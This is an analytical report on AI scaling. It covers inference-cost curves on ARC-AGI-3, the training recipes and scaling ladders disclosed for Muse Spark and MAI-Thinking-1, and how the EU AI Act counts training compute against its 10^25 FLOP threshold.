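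ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. OpenAI had not tuned o3 for it, and the released o3 scored 2.9 per cent at $2.52 per task. Less than a year later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77 per cent at $0.96 per task. The progress was therefore not confined to one overused set of puzzles, though some of it may still have come from practice on the format, which ARC-AGI-2 shares with ARC-AGI-1.

### GPT-6 Astra and a cost axis that runs backwards

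ARC Prize changed the format altogether in 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The test also takes into account how many actions the player needs compared with the number needed by people who had never seen the games.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the leading score on 24 July as 30.2 per cent. Six weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the provider adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

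ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 per cent, $26,098 | 98.6 per cent, $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3 per cent, $37,317 | 98.4 per cent, $18,147 |
| High | 54.8 per cent, $40,705 | 99.9 per cent, $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6 per cent, $48,090 | 98.4 per cent, $19,285 |
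| Low | 17.5 per cent, $38,166 | 98.0 per cent, $21,298 |
| None | 35.2 per cent, $49,791 | 96.7 per cent, $23,457 |

At maximum effort, changing the harness added 36 percentage points and cut the cost by a third. The parameters stayed the same, so training compute can't explain any of the difference. ARC Prize found that the provider adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning presumably has less to work out again at each turn.

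On the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 35.2 to 62.7 per cent between no reasoning and maximum effort, while the total cost nearly halved. Fitting A = a + b log C to these results would give a negative slope b, as if more compute made the model worse. More likely, extra reasoning before each move helps the model work out the game sooner and finish in fewer moves, which reduces the number of requests and so the total cost.

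On a single puzzle, a tester can set the amount of compute and then measure the score. In a long game, the tester sets only the effort per step, and total compute depends partly on how well the model plays. A curve of score against total cost therefore doesn't isolate the effect of compute on score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes lines that connect one model's results at several reasoning levels and typically flatten as thinking time grows, but Astra's points on the standard harness do not form such a line.

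With the provider adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, but it was more expensive than human testers. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332, which would pay for nearly 1,000 completed games, and ARC Prize had planned hundreds of games in all.

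ARC Prize reports results from both harnesses. The standard one allows a fairer comparison between companies, while the provider adapter gives results closer to what a customer can get. An inference scaling curve therefore describes a model together with its harness, and it can shift by tens of points when a developer changes only the software around the model. The curves for o1 and o3 came from single questions, where the harness has much less effect.

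### How much of the gain comes from inference

The falling prices are relevant to a dispute over why reasoning models have improved. Developers can improve a model by training it more or by letting it think for longer, but only longer thinking raises the cost of every answer. In October 2025, Ord argued that longer thinking accounted for most of the improvement so far. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that training and longer thinking contributed about equally.

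Both analyses compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model is the older one with reasoning training added. Epoch AI fitted an S-curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for models from one family, and used it to estimate how much pretraining compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one's score. The answer was about ten times as much, though individual estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved roughly half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 3, with extended thinking turned off. Thinking for longer accounted for the rest.

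Ord instead compared the two models at the same number of tokens. On difficult problems from MATH, he attributed 6 percentage points of the gain to training and another 28, or 82 per cent of the total, to longer reasoning, which used up to 30 times as many tokens. Longer reasoning accounted for 63 per cent of the gain on graduate-level science questions and 92 per cent on a mock version of AIME.

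The estimates differ mostly because of how they treat Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned off. Epoch AI notes that the newer model writes two to three times as many tokens as the older one overall, even before extended thinking adds more. By Ord's figures for MATH, a tenfold increase in tokens adds about 19 points, so doubling or tripling them adds 6 to 9. Adding those points to the 6 from training raises the share from 18 per cent to between 34 and 44 per cent, not far from Epoch AI's estimate of half.

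Ord's division better estimates what a developer must pay per answer, since customers use those extra tokens whether or not the model labels them as thinking. Epoch AI's division is closer to what a user gains by switching to the newer model without extended thinking. Both rely on a guess about how Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and neither covers the models of 2026. Epoch AI also found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined. Its examples of little or no gain include guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction.

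Even if Ord is right about the share, the extra cost of a particular result may not last long. In late 2025, Poetiq built a harness that made Gemini 3 Pro propose, check and revise its answers. ARC Prize (2025) reports that this raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 per cent at $0.81 per task to 54 per cent at $31, about 38 times the price. A few months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77 per cent for less than a dollar per task.

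Long reasoning can also be wasteful. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, and both solved it. The number of tokens a model uses is therefore an upper limit on what the problem requires, and a later model may need far fewer. But developers move on to harder problems as the old ones get cheaper to solve, so total spending on inference may not fall even if the price of each result does.

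## Muse Spark and MAI-Thinking-1, two disclosures from 2026

In 2026 Meta and Microsoft each described how a new model scales, and both accounts start from an older kind of pretraining scaling law. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*, a launch post from 8 April, shows scaling curves for pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference but omits most of the quantities behind them. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June, gives the model's size, data, hardware and most of its training recipe. The two accounts are a direct test of the claim that leading developers have abandoned the published laws.

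### Muse Spark's three curves

Muse Spark is the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. It accepts text, images and speech and can use tools. People outside the company can't download it, as they could Meta's earlier Llama models.

For the pretraining curve, Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models trained with its new recipe and compared the FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance. It concluded that the recipe matches Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute.

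This figure describes the recipe and does not give the size of Muse Spark's own training run. Muse Spark is a better model than Maverick, so Meta presumably used more compute than it needed to match Maverick. The factor of ten also combines improvements to the architecture, the training algorithm and the choice of data. Better-chosen data can inflate the factor if it resembles the test material, and Meta does not describe the training data or the test material.

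The RL charts measure compute in training steps. One plots pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems, where pass@16 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 16 attempts. Both rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meta takes this to mean that RL made the model more reliable without narrowing the range of its solutions. The argument is reasonable, because a model that only became more consistent on problems it could already solve would improve in pass@1 but barely in pass@16. The other chart shows that accuracy also rose on problems held out of training.

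An RL step is a poor unit of compute because its FLOP count depends on how much the model writes. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning during RL. On some tests, including the mathematics contest AIME, the model improved by reasoning for longer, then compressed its reasoning to far fewer tokens, and then lengthened it again. Compute per step therefore probably rose, fell and rose again within a single run.

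An invented example shows how this can distort a slope. Suppose that attempts average 4,000 tokens over the first 1,000 steps, and that the pass rate rises by 3 percentage points over the next 1,000. The number of steps has doubled, so the gain is 10 points per tenfold increase in steps. If attempts in the second stretch averaged 12,000 tokens, total compute quadrupled, and the gain is only 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. If compression cut the average to 2,000 tokens, total compute grew by half, and the gain is 17 points. Removing the numbers from OpenAI's o1 axes left the slopes intact, but when steps replace FLOP, the same plotted slope can correspond to compute slopes that differ by a factor of three.

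The inference curve concerns agents working in parallel. Meta argues that they raise scores without making users wait much longer. Eight agents that each write 10,000 tokens take about as long as one agent that writes 10,000, but they use eight times the compute. A comparison by waiting time leaves out this extra compute, which Meta has to pay for.

Muse Spark's "contemplating" mode runs several agents that propose, refine and combine solutions. Meta reports that this mode scored 58 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. According to the article *Life After Llama*, the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 39.9 per cent in the ordinary thinking mode. Meta and Artificial Analysis may have tested under different conditions, and nobody outside Meta can calculate how much compute the additional 18 points required.

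To put units on these curves, an outsider would need at least the following, none of which Meta's text provides:

- **Pretraining:** the number of parameters, the architecture, the number of tokens, and the constants of the fitted law.
- **RL:** the number of attempts per step, their average length, and the number of active parameters, which together give the FLOP per step.
- **Inference:** the number of tokens used by each arrangement of agents.

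### Microsoft's scaling ladder

Meta and Microsoft AI both use the term "scaling ladder", but for different things. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta's ladder consists of successive generations of Muse, and that the company uses each one to validate its approach before training a larger one. Microsoft AI's ladder is a series of models of increasing size, all trained with one recipe. The company uses the series to decide whether a change is worth making.

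MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 34.7 billion active and 962 billion total parameters. Its layers alternate between ordinary feed-forward networks and sets of 512 experts, with each token using eight experts per set. In the ladder, the number of layers determines nearly everything else about a model, including its width. The last column of the table shows training compute, calculated as C = 6ND with 100 training tokens per active parameter, the low end of the range Microsoft AI uses for most architecture tests.

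| Layers | Active parameters | Total parameters | FLOP at 100 tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 365 million | 3.9 billion | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 18 | 760 million | 13 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 24 | 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| 30 | 2.6 billion | 58 billion | 4.1 × 10²¹ |
| 36 | 4.0 billion | 100 billion | 9.6 × 10²¹ |
| 42 | 6.1 billion | 159 billion | 2.2 × 10²² |
| 66 | 21.7 billion | 615 billion | 2.8 × 10²³ |
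| 78 | 35.6 billion | 1,015 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ |

Microsoft AI describes 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter as near the optimum of the 2022 law, but that law's rule of thumb is 20. Sparsity probably accounts for much of the difference, although the mixture-of-experts law of Tian and colleagues gives only about 56 at DeepSeek-V3's budget. Microsoft AI does not explain how it arrived at its range.

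The company deliberately overtrains its main models, at 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter. MAI-Thinking-1's base model was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, or about 865 per active parameter. It was then trained on another 3.55 trillion in a stage with more science and mathematics and longer documents. Predictions from the ladder therefore have to extrapolate in training length as well as model size.

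Outsiders can check the compute of this run in two ways, which they cannot do for Grok 4 or GPT-5. The formula C = 6ND gives about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining. Microsoft AI also reports that it used 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at about 20 per cent of their peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that it lost 51 hours, or a tenth of the run, to interruptions and slowdowns. The run therefore lasted about 21 days, and the chips performed about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding the lost time. The two results differ by only 8 per cent, and the hardware estimate includes some computation that 6ND leaves out.

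### Calculating an efficiency gain

To compare a proposed change with its current recipe, Microsoft AI first fits a law to the current ladder:

L = f(C) = AC^(−α) + E

L is the loss, C the training cost in FLOP or hours, E the loss that more compute cannot remove, and A and α are fitted constants. OpenAI used the same form for GPT-4. Suppose that a model with the proposed change reaches a loss L′ at a cost C′. The efficiency gain is the cost at which the current recipe would reach that loss, divided by C′:

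EG = f⁻¹(L′)/C′

Microsoft AI's account of pretraining does not include the fitted values of A, α and E, so this worked example uses invented values and assumes that the current recipe follows L = 0.80 × (C/10²⁰)^(−0.10) + 1.00.

1. A model with the proposed change uses 10²¹ FLOP and reaches a loss of 1.620.
2. The current recipe would reach 1.635 with the same compute.
3. Setting f(C) to 1.620 and solving for C gives 1.28 × 10²¹ FLOP.
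4. The efficiency gain is 1.28, so the current recipe would need 28 per cent more compute.

The curve is so flat that a difference of only 0.015 in loss corresponds to more than a quarter of the training budget. At 10²² FLOP, where the curve is flatter, the same difference gives a gain of about 1.36.

The calculation can also be written without A. If L_b is the current recipe's loss at cost C′, then

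EG = ((L_b − E)/(L′ − E))^(1/α)

The result still depends heavily on E, which nobody can observe directly. Raising E from 1.00 to 1.20 in the example, with α and the two losses fixed, increases the gain from 1.28 to 1.44. A new fit would probably change α as well and offset part of that increase.

Microsoft AI's L also differs from the ordinary pretraining loss because it combines losses on nearly 40 collections of held-out text. Code gets half the weight, science and mathematics 17.5 per cent each, general knowledge 10 per cent and other languages 5 per cent. Another developer would choose different texts and weights, so it could not reuse Microsoft AI's constants even if the company published them.

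The method yields figures that outsiders can interpret. The efficiency gain rose to 1.69 from the second to the fourth version of Microsoft's architecture. Training also went from achieving 22 per cent of peak chip speed to 20 per cent, so the gain per chip-hour was about 1.5. Meta's factor of more than ten is a similar ratio, but it compares a complete new recipe with an older model, so the two figures do not show that Meta improved faster than Microsoft.

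### Sparsity gains in FLOP and in hours

Microsoft AI trained separate ladders with 256, 512 and 1,024 experts per MoE layer, keeping eight experts active for each token. The table lists the efficiency gains over 256 experts, as marked on the company's charts.

| Held-out text | 512 experts | 1,024 experts |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| Code | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| Mathematics | 1.20 | 1.33 |
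| Science and engineering | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Other languages | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Weighted average | 1.19 | 1.35 |

These results agree with the published MoE laws. General knowledge gained slightly more than mathematics, but Microsoft AI measured only how well the models predict mathematical text. Nakamura and colleagues found the decline in scores on problems, so the table does not settle whether sparsity harms reasoning.

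Microsoft AI chose 512 experts, although 1,024 gave a lower loss, to balance quality against training and inference efficiency. In another comparison, the better design depended on whether efficiency was measured in FLOP or training time. A design with a moderately sparse MoE layer at every level, including one expert shared by all tokens, had an efficiency gain over the alternating design of 1.03 in FLOP but only 0.82 in training time. Microsoft AI kept the alternating design, which is consistent with Sarkar and colleagues' argument for counting cluster time.

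### Data that helped only the smaller models

Microsoft AI saw one result from the ladder reverse at larger scale when it compared two mixtures of training data for an earlier generation of models. One mixture was about half code, and the other had much more science and mathematics. In models with 5 billion active parameters, the science-heavy mixture gave a lower loss on held-out scientific text, as intended. Microsoft AI then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy model led early on, but the code-heavy model overtook it midway and finished with the lower loss on scientific text.

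The company traced the reversal to two sources of scientific text that was good but had many near-duplicates and little variety. These sources made up 11.8 per cent of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3 per cent of the other. The company hypothesises that a large model runs out of things to learn from such text sooner than a small one does. Each of the two large runs used about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, so few outsiders could have discovered this.

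Neither of the well-known dense laws could have predicted the reversal, because both describe a fixed collection of text. Microsoft AI's final mixture has 29.2 trillion unique tokens, but the model saw them very unequally:

| Source | Unique tokens | Share of training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 trillion | 54.6 per cent | 2.2 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 trillion | 15.8 per cent | 2.2 |
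| General web text | 8.1 trillion | 14.9 per cent | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 trillion | 5.4 per cent | 5.3 |

The rest came from books, journals, PDF files and text in other languages. Microsoft AI limited every collection to eight passes. In its later tests on the ladder, it also reduced the size of each source so that a small model would repeat its data as often as the large one. With these precautions, the best mixture remained the best at 2.8 times the compute, though that increase is small compared with the gap between the tests and the final run.

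MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining data includes no text generated by language models, and Microsoft AI also avoided training on the outputs of other developers' models at later stages. The model's compute is therefore easier to define than that of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which was trained on solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft AI does not name all its datasets or suppliers, citing privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons.

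### An RL recipe without an RL total

Microsoft AI began RL with a model that had never seen written-out reasoning. It used a version of GRPO, the method that strengthens the better of several attempts at each problem, with two changes:

- **A target for variety.** GRPO limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. Microsoft AI loosened this limit when the model's choices became too uniform and tightened it when they became too random.
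- **A limit on extreme changes.** GRPO leaves some updates unlimited, and these occasionally wrecked a run. Microsoft AI capped them too.

The model first attempted each problem 16 times. If between 5 and 80 per cent of those attempts succeeded, it made a full set of 128. Microsoft AI trained on the problem only if the success rate was then between 10 and 80 per cent. The company raised the limit on each attempt from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in stages, doubling it each time.

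The company trained three specialist models this way: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming; one for software engineering and tool use; and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on their output and finished with a short round of RL. Adding scientific problems to the software model's training improved its tool use, but training on software tasks did not affect scientific reasoning.

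Long runs sometimes collapsed, especially early in the project, because small numerical differences built up between the software that generated the attempts and the software that trained the model on them. To recover, Microsoft AI collected about a million successful attempts from the run, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on them, and continued from there. It used the same technique to carry its progress over to newer pretrained models.

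The company's chart for the scientific specialist joins results from several pretrained models, restarts and length limits. Such a chart can look nearly straight even if every stretch of it would have levelled off if training had continued. The company's claim of "log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps" is therefore compatible with the S-curve of Khatri and colleagues.

Microsoft AI's account measures RL progress in steps, as Meta's does, and gives no total in FLOP. But it provides enough for a rough estimate. Each training batch had up to 12,000 attempts, and generating a token and learning from it takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter. The average length of an attempt and the exact number of steps are missing. For 5,000 steps, the total would be:

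| Average length of an attempt | FLOP per step | Total | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 3 per cent |
| 50,000 tokens | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 8.3 × 10²³ | 13 per cent |

The estimate excludes attempts on problems that the company screened out, so the true figure could be higher. By this estimate, RL still accounts for a minor share of the FLOP, roughly as in DeepSeek-R1. RL's share of hardware time would be larger. In the biggest RL job, 4,096 of the 4,864 GB300 chips generated attempts and the other 768 updated the model.

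### Distance from the leading models

Neither model was the best available when it was released. According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at release, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each scored 57. It also trailed GPT-5.4 by 10 points on Artificial Analysis's coding index. Muse Spark used 59 million tokens to complete the main index, about half as many as GPT-5.4, so Meta's penalty on long reasoning seems to have worked. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models on one coding leaderboard.

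Microsoft AI acknowledges that MAI-Thinking-1 "does not lead the field". The model scored 97.0 per cent on AIME 2025. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, it scored 52.8 per cent, against 57.7 for GPT-5.4 and 58.6 for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 46.0 per cent against GPT-5.4's 75.1. The figures for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 come from their developers, who may have tested under different conditions. Human raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 43 per cent of comparisons and preferred Opus in 52 per cent.

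Microsoft AI also compared models before RL, which is closer to what a pretraining law predicts. Companies split text into tokens differently, so the team measured bits per byte, which is the number of bits needed to encode a text using the model's predictions, divided by the text's length in bytes. A loss of 0.69 nats per token is about 1 bit per token, or about 0.25 bits per byte if the average token is four bytes long.

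This comparison needs a model's probabilities, which most commercial interfaces do not provide, so it covers only Microsoft AI's models and open-weight ones. On program code, DeepSeek's V4 Pro did best with 0.240 bits per byte, followed by MAI-Thinking-1's base model with 0.244 and Kimi K2 with 0.248. The order was the same on scientific, mathematical and question-and-answer text. V4 Pro is larger, with 49 billion active and 1.6 trillion total parameters. Microsoft AI had an advantage because the tests came from the same suite that guided its development, and the code came from its own training software. DeepSeek's lead is therefore more convincing than Microsoft AI's lead over Kimi K2.

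### Whether the old laws carry over

Meta and Microsoft AI still use the method behind the published scaling laws. Meta fitted a scaling law to small models to judge its new recipe. Microsoft AI fits one to every new baseline, and it used scaling-law estimates to work out how much computing capacity its cluster needed. It is much closer to the truth to say that the two developers have abandoned the published constants. At MAI-Thinking-1's budget, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a dense model with 228 billion parameters, trained on 4.6 trillion tokens. Microsoft AI used about a seventh as many active parameters and more than six times as many tokens.

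Lu has an explanation for why the method outlasts the numbers. He calls the classical equation a ratio law, because it describes how loss changes relative to compute and does not tie a particular budget to a particular ability. Choosing the best N and D for each budget in the 2022 equation reduces it to

L ≈ E + KC^(−κ), where κ = αβ/(α + β)

With the 2022 exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, κ is about 0.154, so multiplying compute by ten reduces the avoidable loss, L − E, by about 30 per cent, whether the starting budget is 10²⁰ or 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither K nor the unit of compute affects that percentage.

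Progress over time then depends on how quickly efficiency improves. Lu illustrates this with κ = 0.063 and a constant annual budget of physical resources. If efficiency doubles every two years, his formula implies that the avoidable loss falls by about 25 per cent in ten years, compared with about 14 per cent if efficiency does not improve.

Microsoft AI's practice partly supports this argument. The company measures efficiency gain as a ratio of two amounts of compute, treating an improvement as equivalent to having more compute. If an improvement were equivalent to k times as much compute at every scale, only the constant A would change, and the efficiency gain would equal k at every step of the ladder. A developer could then measure k once on a small model and rely on it for larger ones.

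The company does not assume this, and it tests changes at several sizes because it has often seen their benefits shrink as compute increases. The two data mixtures are a more serious counterexample. The science-heavy one was better for small models but worse for large ones, and no constant multiple of compute can describe that reversal.

The exponent κ also limits portability, because a ratio carries over from one developer to another only if both have the same κ. With Lu's illustrative value of 0.063, a tenfold increase in compute removes only about 14 per cent of the avoidable loss, less than half of what the 2022 exponents imply. Neither Meta nor Microsoft AI gives its exponent in the text, so outsiders can confirm that both companies use curves of the familiar kind but cannot check whether the slopes are familiar too.

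The effects of later training are even harder to predict with a pretraining law. Microsoft AI lowered its learning rate to a tenth of the peak by the end of pretraining, rather than the more common hundredth, because the smaller reduction gave better results after RL. It could not test every pretraining decision this way, since running the whole of RL for each candidate data mixture would have taken too much compute. The company describes finding the pretraining measures that best predict final performance as an open problem. In their chess study, Shen and colleagues found a close link between pretraining loss and results after RL, but they studied only a single family of small models trained on one kind of data.

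Meta and Microsoft both had reason to show investors and customers that a rebuilt training programme was working, and neither had the leading model. Their disclosures are direct evidence about their own practice and only indirect evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But all five companies have the same economic reason to fit scaling laws, and it is stronger for those with larger training runs. Microsoft AI used 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, roughly a hundredth of the low estimate for GPT-6 Astra's whole training run, and a mistake discovered only after a run of Astra's size would be far more expensive.

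## Compute thresholds and forecasts that assume the older relation

Meta and Microsoft AI use scaling laws to choose between designs, while lawmakers and forecasters have used training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. Compute is convenient because a developer knows the approximate size of a training run long before there is a model to test. But it works as a stand-in only if ability rises with total training FLOP in roughly the same way for every developer. The EU's AI Act relies on that relation to identify the models subject to its strictest rules for general-purpose AI, and some forecasters have used it to predict the length of tasks AI systems will be able to complete.

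### The presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It classes some of them as models "with systemic risk", whose providers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Article 51 gives two ways into the stricter class. The European Commission's *Article 51* page has the text as it stood on 27 July 2026:

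- The model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models.
- The Commission decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

Under the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission must amend this threshold when necessary to reflect developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

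The threshold is fixed, but the standard set by "the most advanced models" changes over time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the level of high-impact capabilities will change as models improve. By the estimates in earlier sections, GPT-4 used about twice the threshold in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra probably used at least 60 times as much in 2026.

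The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It prefers compute because a provider can easily estimate it, and because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure. Compute can also be estimated before there is a finished model to benchmark. A provider has to estimate the total before starting the main pretraining run, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

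### What the Commission counts

The guidelines aren't legally binding, but they set out the interpretation that the Commission will use in enforcement. Their general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. An annex then applies the rule to particular cases:

| Use of compute | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
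| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including data later discarded | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing that do not improve the model | No |
| Experiments that help only through what researchers learn from them | No |
| Training a parent model used in distillation, where one model learns from another's output | No |
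| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |

The annex does not mention reinforcement learning (RL) by name. Its general rule covers the computation that updates the model's parameters. The rule also seems to cover the computation used to generate the model's attempts at problems, since these are private data generated for training. If so, the rule on discarded data is important. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the computation used to generate all 100.

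The training compute total excludes inference for customers. The Act's recital 111 refers to methods that enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", so longer reasoning or parallel agents at the time of use do not count. For example, OpenAI's larger o3 run on ARC-AGI-1 did not increase the model's training compute.

Developers had left open whether to count the compute used to train parent models, and the guidelines exclude it. Nvidia would therefore leave DeepSeek-R1's training out of the total for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, even though Ultra learned from R1's solutions. This makes the total easier to calculate but a worse measure of what the student model can do.

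If a provider continues to train its own model after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the total. A model can therefore cross the threshold months after its launch. A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

Under this one-third rule, a company that modifies a model can take on a provider's duties sooner if the original developer hasn't disclosed its training compute. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a company could modify it with up to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP before taking on those duties. If the company neither knew the original figure nor could estimate it, a default limit would apply instead. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, that limit is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a third of the 10²³ FLOP above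 which the Commission generally regards a language model as general-purpose. The limit based on DeepSeek-V3's actual compute is more than 30 times higher.

### Adding up MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's June 2026 model, MAI-Thinking-1, is close enough to the threshold to show how much the counting rules matter. The calculation below uses published figures and does not determine the model's legal status.

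The model has 34.7 billion active parameters and saw 33.55 trillion tokens in pretraining and the further training stage that followed. By C = 6ND, that took

6 × 34.7 × 10⁹ × 33.55 × 10¹² ≈ 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This leaves 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the threshold. Whether the total crosses it depends mainly on RL. The formula omits RL compute because it has no term for attempts the model generates itself.

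The choice of parameter count matters even more. The guidelines give the formula as C ≈ 6PD, where P is the *total* number of parameters, and cite the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. The Commission offers this formula only for "some dense" language models, so a provider of a mixture-of-experts model has to count the operations that actually take place. Wrongly applying the formula to MAI-Thinking-1's 962 billion total parameters would give 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 19 times the threshold.

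At about 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, RL would need about 11 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Microsoft AI does not give the exact amount of RL, so the next table assumes full batches of 12,000 attempts, 50,000 tokens per attempt and 5,000 steps per run.

| What the total includes | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Training on 33.55 trillion tokens | 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The above and one RL run | 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
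| The above and two more RL runs, one for each specialist model | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The above and an equal number of discarded attempts | 10.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The discarded attempts use only 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, because the model generates them but is not trained on them. In this example, they still push the total over the threshold. If each attempt were 10,000 tokens long, the last total would be only 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

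It is also unclear whether the specialists' RL should count. The guidelines exclude the training of parent models used in distillation, even when the parent and the final model are the same, and the specialists could qualify as parent models because Microsoft AI fine-tuned the final model on their output. But Microsoft AI trained them solely to improve this model, and the general rule includes all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If the exclusion applies, the provider would count the compute used to generate the training data and run the short final round of RL, but not the compute used to train the specialists.

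The excluded research also uses a lot of compute. Microsoft AI's two large runs to compare data mixtures took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. They seem to be excluded as experiments that help only through what people learn from them, but including them would bring the total to 12.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not counting any RL.

The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes to be accurate within 30 per cent. An estimate of 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore correspond to a true value of up to 10.1 × 10²⁴. For a model this close to the threshold, the permitted error alone can put the estimate on the wrong side of it.

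### Can a compute threshold survive the new methods?

In January 2025, before the guidelines existed, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws of this kind could lose their basis. He argued that pretraining had been unusually easy to regulate because large runs needed scarce chips that governments could track, few companies could afford such runs, and scaling laws gave a rough forecast of what each run would produce. A regulator could therefore watch a handful of companies and leave everyone else alone.

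Caputo's "pretraining frontier" is the highest level of capability that developers can reach by scaling up pretraining alone. If progress beyond that level comes from better reasoning methods or other innovations, more companies could catch up with the leaders, and their compute would be less informative about their models. Although the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is legally a presumption, he expected it to work as a cut-off in practice, because regulators have limited staff and need some way to decide which models to examine. The threshold might then fail to account for the real source of a model's abilities unless regulators interpreted "cumulative compute" quite broadly.

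DeepSeek-R1 is a good example of what he feared. Pretraining its base model and then training it with RL took at most about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, less than half the threshold, yet it scored about as well as o1. Epoch AI gives an illustration of two equally capable models, one of which used about nine times as much training compute as the other. If the larger total were 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the smaller would be about 2.2 × 10²⁴, and the law would presume high-impact capabilities only for the model that used more compute.

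CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, also criticizes thresholds based on compute alone, arguing that they depart from the AI Act's original technologically neutral approach. A law that defined the most strictly regulated class of models only by their capabilities would not need revising each time developers changed their methods, though it would be harder to apply before training.

Six months after Caputo's paper, the guidelines broadened the phrase to include compute used to generate private synthetic data and any other compute that improves the model. This covers most of the FLOP used in RL and answers part of his objection, but it does not address inference at the time of use or a small model that gets its abilities from a larger one.

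Even where RL counts toward a threshold, measuring it in FLOP understates its share of the cost, because a GPU-hour of RL may add only about a fifth as many FLOP as a GPU-hour of pretraining. A developer that moved half of its GPU time from pretraining to RL could spend the same amount, get a better model, and report a much smaller total.

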